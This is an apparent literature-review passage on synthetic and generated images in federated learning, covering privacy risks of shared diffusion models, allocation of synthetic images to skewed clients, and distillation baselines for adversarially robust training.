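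Uploading a generator can compromise privacy because a diffusion model can reproduce features of its training images. Researchers have also studied attacks that try to determine whether a particular image was in the training set. *FederatedFactory* (2026), which proposes generative learning in a single exchange for clients with extremely skewed data, cites this research. It also cites a study finding that contamination with AI-generated data reduces the variety of pathology in medical datasets and makes diagnosis less reliable. A balanced synthetic pool that omits unusual cases could therefore be worse for a hospital than a small pool of real images.

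Clients could also generate images with a public text-to-image model, which does not need to be trained on their photographs. *WHERE to Generate Matters* (2026) examines how to allocate a limited number of synthetic images for label-skewed clients. The results of Zhao and colleagues suggest that the most skewed clients should receive images first, because a few balanced images help them most. For adversarial training, the images would also have to be good enough for models to learn robust features from them, and in centralised experiments the quality of generated images mattered more than their number.

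Distillation needs no labels for the substitute images. The server collects the clients' networks, records their combined predictions on a separate set of images, and trains one network to reproduce them. *FedProphet* (2024) includes two such methods, adapted for adversarial training, among its baselines. Its experiments use 100 clients, ten of which take part in each round, and about 80% of each client's CIFAR-10 images come from two classes. This setting is harder than one with five or ten clients that all take part in every round. A direct test of synthetic data could keep this setting, replace a pool of real photographs with the same number of generated ones, and compare natural accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack.
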